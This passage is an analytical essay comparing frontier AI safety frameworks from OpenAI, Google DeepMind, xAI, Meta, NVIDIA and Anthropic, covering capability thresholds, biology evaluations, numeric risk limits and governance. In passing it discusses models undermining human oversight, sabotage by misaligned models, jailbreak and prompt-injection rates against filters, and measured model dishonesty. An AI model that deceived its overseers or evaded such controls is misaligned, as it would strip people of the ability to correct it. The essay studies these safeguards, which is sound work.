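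The automated results go into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects their interpretation. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI, reads the report and can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. Heron, the invented biology model, scored 68 percent against an indicative threshold of 60. The group could declare Heron High on that evidence or ask for a deep dive such as the trial with novices. The framework presents the group's options as examples, and the only one that clears a model without further work applies when scores stay below their limits. A high score therefore makes it harder to clear a model without further work, but it doesn't automatically mean the model has crossed the threshold.

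The committee can also find that a model has crossed a threshold even when its scores are low, because specialists may have seen something the tests missed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for instance, cites both expert assessments and test results to support the finding that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

If a model crosses a threshold, staff list the plausible ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards for each. They then decide how to measure how well each safeguard works and set an efficacy threshold that it should meet. To address the risk from a malicious user, they can argue that the person will not be able to get dangerous help, that monitoring will stop the person before the harm becomes unacceptable, or that only trustworthy people will have access. One of these arguments can be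 enough for a given route to harm. To address the risk from a misaligned model, they can argue, among other things, that it cannot act on its own, that overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the access needed to cause harm.

A Safeguards Report collects these arguments along with the evidence, its limitations and an estimate of the residual risk. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more safeguard tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. It must try to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

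This process produces only a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who has the final say. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the framework puts it. If a member opposes a launch, the chair or the chief executive can overrule them, and leadership can decline to reappoint them.

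OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. OpenAI also records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so an executive who overrules the group leaves evidence, at least inside the company. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the determination to the chief executive and one other officer. OpenAI involves more people in the assessment but similarly leaves final authority with senior executives.

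The advisers also depend on the staff who run the tests, which at OpenAI has been the preparedness team's job. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### A framework under revision

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting this framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described in it. OpenAI also said it was adding safeguards earlier in development and monitoring the whole process more closely.

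The rewriting did not delay Astra's assessment. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity and linked to version 2 as the framework OpenAI had applied. Four weeks later, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the written safety arguments it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a major training run. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says OpenAI is still preparing a framework to codify these practices.

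OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI described at the time as the foundation of its approach. The newer document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, so either document alone gives an incomplete list of the risks OpenAI assesses.

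### Setting the limits for Critical biology

OpenAI rated Astra High in biology after the model exceeded three of the four limits for that level. The company then had to decide whether Astra was Critical, and its assessment shows where indicative thresholds come from.

OpenAI reasoned that an expert trying to create a new biological threat would face several obstacles, including designing the pathogen. It used four tests of biological prediction as proxies for design skill. One was already in use. The other three were new and used unpublished laboratory data so that a model could not have learned the answers from the internet.

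| Test | What the model predicts | Limit | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | How well variants of a virus used to deliver genes will assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 function | How single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.42 |
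| Phage–plasmid evolution | Which mutations will appear next as a virus and its bacterial host's DNA evolve together | 9.40 (lower is better) | 13.13 |

In the AAV test, developed by Dyno Therapeutics, the model gets 5,000 virus variants with measurements of how well each one assembles. It then predicts how well 1,100 more assemble, and it can search the web and write and run its own analysis software. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the variants in the right order and about 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288. OpenAI set the limit at 0.600 on the advice of internal and external experts.

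The SHP2 test uses 411 altered versions of the SHP2 protein. The model sees laboratory results for about half of them and predicts the rest, in three sets of experiments. The model's score is the average R², the share of variation in the results that its predictions explain. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. For the coronavirus test, an academic collaborator supplied measurements for three previously uncharacterised viruses and 35 versions of ACE2, the receptor the viruses use to enter cells. The experiments used harmless, non-replicating stand-ins for the viruses.

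The evolution test follows an experiment over 30 days. At each stage, the model is given the data so far and assigns a probability to every mutation that might come next. Its score is the negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model gives less probability to the mutations that occurred. Astra's score is 3.73 above the limit. If OpenAI averages the score over mutations and uses natural logarithms, as is common, Astra gave the real mutations about 40 times less probability than it needed to reach the limit (e^3.73 ≈ 42).

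OpenAI says setting a limit was difficult for each of the three new tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution test, it also used a statistical baseline that predicts mutations from where they had recurred in other runs of the experiment. It calls all four limits preliminary and expects to change them as it learns more.

The limits therefore reflect informed opinion about what would be worrying. A model is not known to become able to design a pathogen when it reaches an R² of 0.60 on a human protein. If the experts had chosen 0.40, Astra would have reached the limit with the same abilities. This is a good reason not to decide a case automatically from such a number, and OpenAI is open about how uncertain the limits are.

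A low score is nevertheless more informative than a high one, provided that staff have drawn out the model's full ability. The SHP2 task is narrower and easier than designing something new, so a model that does poorly on it probably can't do the harder task. A model that did well might still be unable to design a pathogen, and OpenAI would have to investigate. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra without trained refusals on the three new tasks. It scored 0.35 on SHP2, 0.45 on cell entry and 12.58 on evolution, so refusals don't explain why Astra stayed below the limits.

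Astra also scored well below the limits on most tests. It came closest on AAV packaging, where it reached 88 percent of the limit. Small errors in where OpenAI set the other limits would not have changed the outcome. Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AAV packaging, where Sol scored 0.529, or on cell entry, where Sol scored 0.43.

OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical because the model had crossed none of the four limits. This is close to a mechanical reading of the scores, and OpenAI's framework calls for more than that. The four tests also leave out part of the definition. A model is Critical if it can help an expert with a new threat, or if it can complete the synthesis of a regulated threat without human intervention. A regulated pathogen already exists, so making it need not involve any new design, and a model could fail all four design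 tests and still be able to run automated laboratory equipment. OpenAI lists laboratory automation among the obstacles it wants to monitor and has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists on this and other parts of the problem.

Other evidence in the system card was mixed. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that versions of Astra were the first models in its tests to generate designable proteins within the time and computing power allowed. One version also produced the first answer to earn full marks on both parts of a test of evading DNA screening, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would work reliably. On a test of general knowledge about human pathogens, Astra did about as well as its predecessor. None of this shows that Astra was Critical, but the approach is meant to bring such evidence into the decision.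 A published explanation of how the advisory group weighed it would have made the determination easier to assess.

The two tests that OpenAI retired had limits of the same kind, informed by a survey of 20 experts. On the protein-binding test that had leaked the number of correct answers, the limit was 30 percent and Astra scored zero. The other test asked models to design DNA sequences that attach strongly to certain proteins. Its limit was beating a freely available design program 90 percent of the time, and Astra beat it 11.27 percent of the time. OpenAI dropped this test because another AI model judged the designs, so a high score might have shown only that Astra had learned to copy the judge's mistakes. OpenAI says it began work on the replacements before it tested Astra. The timing matters because a company that changed its tests after seeing the results could choose the ones its model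 failed.

### Google DeepMind's version

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April 2026, still centres on Critical Capability Levels. It recommends a security level for each, using a scale from the research institute RAND. A "2+" in the table means RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

| Area | Critical Capability Level | Recommended security |
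|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result | 2+ |
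| Acceleration of AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The new version of Google DeepMind's framework adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this second level if Google DeepMind cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The definition of the level therefore sets the standard of proof, whereas OpenAI's definitions describe what a model can do and leave that standard to the people who apply them.

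Google DeepMind tests for these levels with "early warning evaluations". It carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. It reassesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the change could undermine the reasons for considering its risk acceptable. To assess AI research capabilities, the company can also look at its own research progress, because nobody is likely to put much more effort into using Google's models for AI research than Google itself. An outside attacker, by contrast, might put more effort into extracting weapons advice from a model than Google's testers do.

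Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, so that it is warned before a model reaches that level between two assessments. The threshold can draw on expert opinion as well as test results, so it isn't necessarily a number. If Google DeepMind had built Heron, the model's score of 68 percent might have set off an alert. Staff would then have studied how close Heron was to the critical level and prepared a response, which would usually mean applying safeguards. If they had found that Heron was still far from the level and that its risk was acceptable, they could have moved the alert threshold instead.

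That option is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. It also lets the company respond to an alarm by making the alarm less sensitive, and the framework sets no limit on how often the company may do so. Anthropic's first policy also let staff rewrite a test after a false alarm, but only while training was paused and through a formal amendment.

The company's criteria for accepting risk depend on what the model has reached:

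- If the model has reached no tracked or critical level, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable for both development and release.
- If it has reached a level for misuse, the safeguards must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external release. The model's weights must also have the recommended security, or security that the company judges adequate on other grounds.
- If it has reached a critical level for AI research, the same conditions apply, and the company must also satisfy the condition on safeguards before high-risk use inside Google, such as automating AI research.

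None of these rules requires deployment safeguards before further development. Security is the only condition, and Google DeepMind can accept less than the recommended level. Its framework has no level at which development must stop automatically, whereas version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires a halt at the Critical level.

The company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable by considering how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. At a critical level it also needs a safety case, which it defines as "an assessable argument" that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A tracked level requires a risk assessment but no safety case.

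The "appropriate governance function" must then find the residual risk acceptable. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't identify this body. Its governance section describes legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating decisions, but not who takes part or who can overrule whom. The same body can allow a small release to trusted testers without the full assessment. OpenAI's advisory group has little formal power, but outsiders at least know that it exists, who appoints it and who can ignore its advice. Readers of Google DeepMind's framework learn none of this, which is a serious omission because the system depends on the quality of that body's judgement.

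### How much assurance is enough

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised clearer standards and "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize' those risks in practice". Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised Anthropic's second policy for leaving too much to the company's own decision-makers, did not think OpenAI had delivered them. His post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (AI Lab Watch, April 2025) credits OpenAI with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, and with giving prominence to the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards say almost nothing about how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

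The objection is about how sure OpenAI has to be. A company could say that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk whether they withstand an amateur for an afternoon or a team of specialists for three months. OpenAI lists ways to measure the difference, such as how much effort testers need to break a safeguard, how quickly staff fix a newly discovered weakness and how many accounts a banned user can create, but it doesn't publish the results that would count as good enough.

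Several groups tested Astra's biology safeguards, with encouraging results. SecureBio found that the protected model refused 82.9 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 percent for its predecessor, and still answered 95.3 percent of harmless ones. In OpenAI's own tests of the most severe requests, the model alone scored 0.998 for safe responses. Four private firms attacked the safeguards and found no way past them that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. But there is no published limit for the refusal rate, so readers cannot tell whether 82.9 percent was a pass or whether 75 percent would have been. OpenAI's published account of these safeguards summarises an internal Safeguards Report and omits details the company considers unsuitable for disclosure, such as information that could help attackers.

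Under OpenAI's framework, staff have to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so every release should have a required level of assurance, even though the framework doesn't state a single level for all releases. A single level would suit few cases. If OpenAI offers a model only to a few vetted laboratories, it can tolerate a filter that would be too weak for the general public. If several safeguards work together, none has to be nearly perfect. OpenAI, like Anthropic, is also less concerned about one dangerous answer than about an attack that works repeatedly. Google DeepMind similarly makes the acceptable level depend on the scope of a release and the record of past misuse.

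Experience with the 2023 framework strengthens this reply. That version set a fairly exact standard, a rating of "medium" or below in repeated capability tests, which OpenAI now calls flawed. The standard measured the wrong quantity. A model that has learned to refuse every question in a test will score low, but an attacker who finds one phrase that switches off the refusals recovers everything the model knows.

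This convincingly answers anyone who wants one number for every safeguard and every release, but it doesn't answer the complaint about commitment. OpenAI chooses the efficacy threshold, measures the safeguard against it and decides whether the result is good enough, and it has not promised to publish the threshold. It could keep its flexibility and still commit itself by recording the threshold for each release before testing the safeguards, then publishing it afterwards without any details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then see whether the company had met its own standard and whether that standard was falling from one model to the next.

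Safety cases, which OpenAI now wants for training and Google DeepMind already requires at its critical levels, would make the reasoning easier to examine. But a safety case is an argument that risk is below some acceptable level, and neither company's framework quantifies that level, so the standard would still be missing.

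## The case for numeric limits on test results or on risk

Companies could supply the missing standard by stating it as a number. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice, but not about whether a result of 4 percent is below a limit of 5 percent. A company that has published a number will also find it harder to decide, after seeing a bad result, that the result was acceptable all along.

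A company can set a limit on test results or on expected harm. Test results are easy to measure, since staff can count how many dangerous questions a model answers. Expected harm, such as the chance that someone will use the model in a biological attack this year, is what people worry about, but staff can only estimate it.

### xAI's limits on test results

Few companies have relied on test limits as openly as xAI, and its two limits remain the clearest trial of the idea, although it has since dropped both. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, set them as "quantitative thresholds" for its Grok models, and its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept them. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of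 honesty under pressure.

The first limit applied to a set of restricted and harmless queries that xAI developed with SecureBio. The answer rate reflects the model's refusals, not its knowledge. It also counts every query equally, so a model could refuse 19 trivial questions, answer the one that matters and come close to passing. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted queries and each attempt is independent, an attacker who asks a question in 20 different wordings has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20).

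The rate also depends on how hard the testers try. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the filter for questions about restricted subjects missed 3 percent of the biology questions. It missed 20 percent when testers added prompt injection, which is text meant to trick the filter. The whole system could do better than this, because the model may still refuse a question that gets past the filter. But xAI's framework didn't specify whether the 1-in-20 limit applied with or without prompt injection, and the 3 percent rate is below that limit while the 20 percent rate is above it. In the same document, xAI corrected a mistake in its earlier model cards. Its broader test of harmful requests covered six languages, but staff had been running only the English requests.

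The choice of test matters just as much. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost no harmful requests in ordinary chat and with 1 percent when users tried jailbreaks, but with 30 percent on AgentHarm, a test in which the model is asked to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud. For restricted chemistry and biology, xAI reported only that its filter refused "almost all direct requests", so readers had no figure to compare with the limit.

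The second limit had similar problems. MASK has 1,000 questions. For each, testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask separately what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

| Model | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning (November 2025) | MASK | 49% |
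| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | Regraded so that obvious role-play doesn't count as lying | 1.9% |

Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. If the 1,000 questions are a fair sample of the situations that matter, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so xAI could not be confident that the model was under the limit. The later rates are far lower, but the test changed too. xAI had a good reason to stop counting role-play, because a model that plays a dishonest character on request isn't deceiving anyone, but readers can't tell how much of the fall from 49 to 1.9 percent comes from more honest models and how much from the new grading. A company can loosen a numeric limit by changing the test, even if the number stays the same.

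The online critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the limits "near-meaningless". It argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, and that meeting the limits is little evidence of safety. The criticism of MASK seems right. A model that lies under pressure in 49 percent of test cases would meet xAI's limit of 50 percent, but this would not show that the model is under human control. xAI also gave no reason for setting the limit at 50 percent rather than 10 percent.

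But the critique also contains the best evidence for numeric limits. xAI had dismissed concerns about the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The critic could answer by quoting the limit, which made no exception for coding models. If xAI had only promised to keep dishonesty "appropriately low", its explanation would have been hard to fault.

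xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, has no numeric limits. xAI now promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm, review "risk tiers" for each danger and leave a safety margin, in language largely taken from the European Union's Code of Practice. It doesn't define the tiers or the size of the margin, and its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company that had the plainest numeric rule has thus moved close to OpenAI's position.

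Six weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) stated that the model was below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which human experts average about 22 percent. The framework contains no limit for this test that a reader could check, but if xAI has one, it is more than three times the expert average.

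### Limits on expected harm

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, which avoids the question of whether a test measures the right thing. For example, a company might decide that its model must not add more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing a billion dollars. The company can also set several limits at once, permitting a lower likelihood for harms that would kill more people.

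In aviation and nuclear power, a company estimates the risk of an activity before going ahead and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds protections and estimates again. Many industries use two limits, such as the British nuclear figures of one in 10,000 and one in a million. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

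AI companies do little of the risk management practised in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from those industries, and the median score was 18 percent.

The analogy has two weaknesses. Aviation has good accident statistics, but there are no such data on AI-assisted pandemics. Other industries also disagree about the limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. British rules for transporting dangerous substances were among the most lenient, and Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels were among the strictest. Better science wouldn't settle which limit is right, because the answer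 depends on how people value lives, benefits and the cost of precautions. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators have a better claim than companies to choose the number.

Whoever chooses a numeric limit also has to decide what it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with one combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same as the three added together. Similarly, an AI company that allows half a percentage point of added risk for each of four kinds of attack allows about two points in total.

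Measured added risk also depends on the baseline, which could be a world without advanced AI or one in which rivals already sell similar models. The second baseline makes each new model look nearly harmless, and Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so.

Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company first models how an attack or accident would happen, then works out how capable an AI system could become before the risk exceeded the acceptable level. That degree of capability becomes the capability threshold, which staff can test for.

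Even here they want the risk estimate to "inform", not determine, the decision. A company might estimate that its capability threshold allows too much risk but keep the threshold anyway, because the capability is very beneficial or the estimate is unreliable. It can also compare the estimated risk of a particular release directly with the risk threshold. Exceeding the threshold could require staff to notify the board or a regulator, or run more tests, without automatically blocking the release.

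Supporters of numeric limits on risk also argue that these limits let a company compare biological and cyber risks in the same units, so it can avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting the other. They add that a regulator can set the level of safety without dictating which safeguards to use, which gives companies a reason to find cheaper or better ones.

### Between a test score and a risk estimate

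Meta and NVIDIA have built systems that go beyond test scores but don't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from the outcomes the company wants to prevent. For each one, staff describe threat scenarios that could lead to it, then the abilities a model would need, then tests for those abilities. One outcome is mass casualties or major financial loss from newly discovered flaws in popular software. In the matching scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, at much lower cost than is possible without such models.

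The model's level depends on these scenarios:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model couldn't substantially contribute to any scenario. Meta can deploy it without specific safeguards against these outcomes.
- **High:** deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta must first reduce the risk to moderate or lower.
- **Critical:** developing the model further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could make a scenario possible that otherwise wouldn't be and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned release. Meta continues development only if the risk is within acceptable levels.

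Meta expects outcomes to stay relevant longer than lists of abilities, which change as models improve. But its risk levels contain no probabilities, so they depend on how people interpret "substantially contribute", much as other frameworks depend on "significantly help". The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the level.

Meta does use numbers to apply these descriptions. In cybersecurity, staff begin with simple hacking challenges and give the model ten attempts at each. If it scores below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower without further testing. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and doesn't deploy it until staff have run harder tests. The rating would be confirmed if, for example, the model carried out a complete attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off any alarms.

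The first limit is stricter than it looks. A model that solves a challenge on only 13 percent of attempts has about a 75 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.87^10). If it were tested with one attempt per challenge, it would score 13 percent and seem harmless.

Unlike OpenAI, Meta also publishes an example of how well its safeguards must work. In the example, a model above the moderate level in biology must respond safely to at least 80 percent of the questions in a test called BioTIER, and to at least 40 percent under every attack in a typical set. A model could therefore pass while responding unsafely to 20 percent of the plain questions and 60 percent of the questions under each attack. These figures can't be compared with xAI's old limit of 5 percent because the companies used different questions. Meta says it may raise its requirement for more capable models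 or riskier releases.

NVIDIA, the chip maker, scores risks instead. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a method the company has applied since August 2025, although it was not developing frontier models at the time. Staff first rate a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest rating becomes its overall score. That score determines who decides whether to approve the model. A frontier model would get 5, because nobody can list everything it might do, and would then need a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee. A model at 4 needs approval from the head of a business unit. Safeguards don't normally lower the score, but using technical means to restrict the model to a well-defined use can.

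In the detailed assessment, staff score each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for very low probability to 4 for high. Each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher values for hazards that last longer, arrive faster, or are harder to detect or predict. The result lies between 1 and 64. In NVIDIA's example, the risk that a model will spread disinformation falls from 49 to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and add hidden watermarks. However, no combination of the published values produces 49, and the closest possible scores are 48 and 64.

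More seriously, the formula doesn't include the number of people harmed. A sudden, permanent harm gets the same severity score whether it affects one person or a million. The formula also treats a high-probability hazard as only four times as likely as a very low-probability one, although the real ratio might be in the thousands. Simkin and colleagues accept that the exact score of a single risk means little, and use the scores to compare models and hazards. That can help engineers choose between designs, but a limit on this score would not be a limit on expected harm.

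### How much help a risk limit allows

To apply a risk threshold, a company needs a quantitative risk model, a calculation that links what an AI model can do to how much harm it is likely to cause. Anterola and colleagues published a simple one in 2026, N × P × h. A more detailed model breaks P, the chance that an attack succeeds, into the steps an attacker must complete. For a biological attack, these might be planning, acquiring the pathogen, growing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

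The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a group has a 25 percent chance of completing each of five steps once it has completed the one before. Its chance of completing all five is 0.25^5, or about 0.1 percent. If ten such groups try each year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 1 percent.

A company decides that its model may add at most 0.5 percentage points to this yearly risk. If the model multiplies each group's chance of success by k, the added risk is approximately

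added risk = N × P × (k − 1)

where N is the number of attempts and P the chance of success without the model. Here N × P is 1 percent, so the added risk reaches 0.5 points when k is 1.5. The model may make success at most 1.5 times as likely.

Safeguards raise this limit. If they remove 90 percent of the added risk, only a tenth of it remains, and k can rise to 6 before the remainder reaches 0.5 points. In general, if L is the limit on added risk and s is the share of it that the safeguards remove, the most the model may multiply success is

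k = 1 + L / (N × P × (1 − s))

A risk threshold can produce capability thresholds in this way. The company could require safeguards of this quality once a model without them would make success 1.5 times as likely, and look for better safeguards before a model without them would make success 6 times as likely.

When an attack has several steps, a model can make success 1.5 times as likely by helping only slightly with each step. For example, if the model raises the chance of completing each of five steps from 25 to 27 percent, the chance of completing all five becomes nearly 1.5 times as high. A test of any one step would need a very large number of participants to detect an improvement of two percentage points.

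The answer also depends heavily on figures that have nothing to do with the model. In this table, only the number of attempts changes.

| Attempts per year | Highest k without safeguards | Highest k with safeguards that remove 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 51 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 100 | about 1.05 | about 1.5 |

A company whose model triples the chance that an attempt to build such a weapon succeeds could release it without safeguards if there were one attempt a year. With ten attempts a year it would need the safeguards, and with 100 it couldn't release the model even with them. No evaluation of the model can show how many attempts there are. Governments may know more, because they have intelligence about who is trying to build these weapons, but they don't usually share it with AI companies.

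The number of attempts may also change once the model is available. If five more groups try because they expect the model to help, the yearly risk rises from 1 percent to 1.5 percent and uses up the company's whole allowance, even if the model is useless to them.

The factor k is also uncertain. Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 scored written plans rather than attacks, and even for plans the uplift could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. With that range for k, the model in this example might need no safeguards or might be too dangerous even with good ones.

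### Hidden estimates

Critics of risk thresholds argue that risk estimates are too uncertain to use. Koessler and colleagues consider this the main argument against relying on the thresholds. The estimates are least reliable for rare disasters, which matter most in frontier AI safety.

The best reply is that a verbal threshold depends on the same estimate, even though the estimate is not stated. Suppose the committee that assessed Heron, the invented biology model, decides that the model gives novices "significant" help but that its filters make the residual risk low enough. Now suppose that 100 groups a year were trying to make a pathogen instead of ten. If the committee would no longer release Heron, its original decision relied on an unwritten belief about the number of attempts. If it would still release Heron, it is willing to accept about ten times as much risk, which people outside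 the company might want to know.

Replacing numbers with words makes uncertainty harder to see without reducing it. A written numerical estimate shows which assumption matters most, and so where more research would help. It also lets experts who disagree point to the figure they dispute.

This reply gives a company good reason to write its estimates down, but not necessarily to let them determine whether it releases a model. Multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If the true chance of completing each of the five steps is 37.5 percent instead of the estimated 25, each estimate is too low by a factor of only 1.5, but the true overall chance is 7.6 times the estimated one.

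A fixed risk limit also gives staff a reason to produce a low estimate. In the example, a team that wants to release a model with k = 2 without safeguards only has to argue that there are five attempts a year instead of ten, which nobody could disprove. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of the attack to a different assessor, so that no one can easily steer the total, and having regulators check the results. Both measures would help, but assessors and regulators would have very little evidence for checking the number of attempts.

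A risk threshold is incomplete without a rule for uncertain estimates, because how a company handles uncertainty can matter more than the limit it announces. A company that followed a rule-out standard would use the worst plausible figure for each input. If it thought there might be anywhere from one to 100 attempts a year, it would have to assume 100, and could release almost no useful biology model without safeguards. If it instead used its best guess of ten, it might accept ten times the risk it meant to.

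For now, the compromise that Koessler and colleagues propose is more convincing than a strict numeric limit on test results or risk. A company that adopts it should publish the calculation with a range for each input. Readers would still not know how many groups are trying to make a pathogen, but they could see what the company had assumed and whether another plausible figure would have changed its decision.

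## The case for published risk reports in place of fixed lines

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version. The old policy named the safeguards a model needed before the company could train or release it. Under the new one, Anthropic publishes a long report on its models' risks every three to six months, explaining why it thinks those risks are justified. The policy still makes a few firm promises, but its most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

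### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that a model is safe, but passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and stronger models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but a company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous can't argue convincingly for action.

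A company also can't implement some safeguards on its own. The top level of RAND's five-level security scale would stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers this "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

The third reason is competition. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

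Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a post. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a Centre for the Governance of AI assessment, one argument for the change concerns incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky also stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken, although they are far weaker than those the later levels would have required.

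Ambiguity about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a weak reason on its own to drop the old promise. Version 2.2 already handled such cases by treating the model as above the threshold, and Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 at what it called a reasonable cost. The approach fails only when safeguards cost too much to apply before it is clear that the model needs them. Most of the case for version 3 therefore rests on cost and competition.

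### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

Version 3.4 has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists what it will do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known types of chemical or biological weapon:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
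| **New types of such weapon:** the model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop them | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security at RAND's fourth level |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** the model has enough access and skill that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Report on its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that it will not do so |
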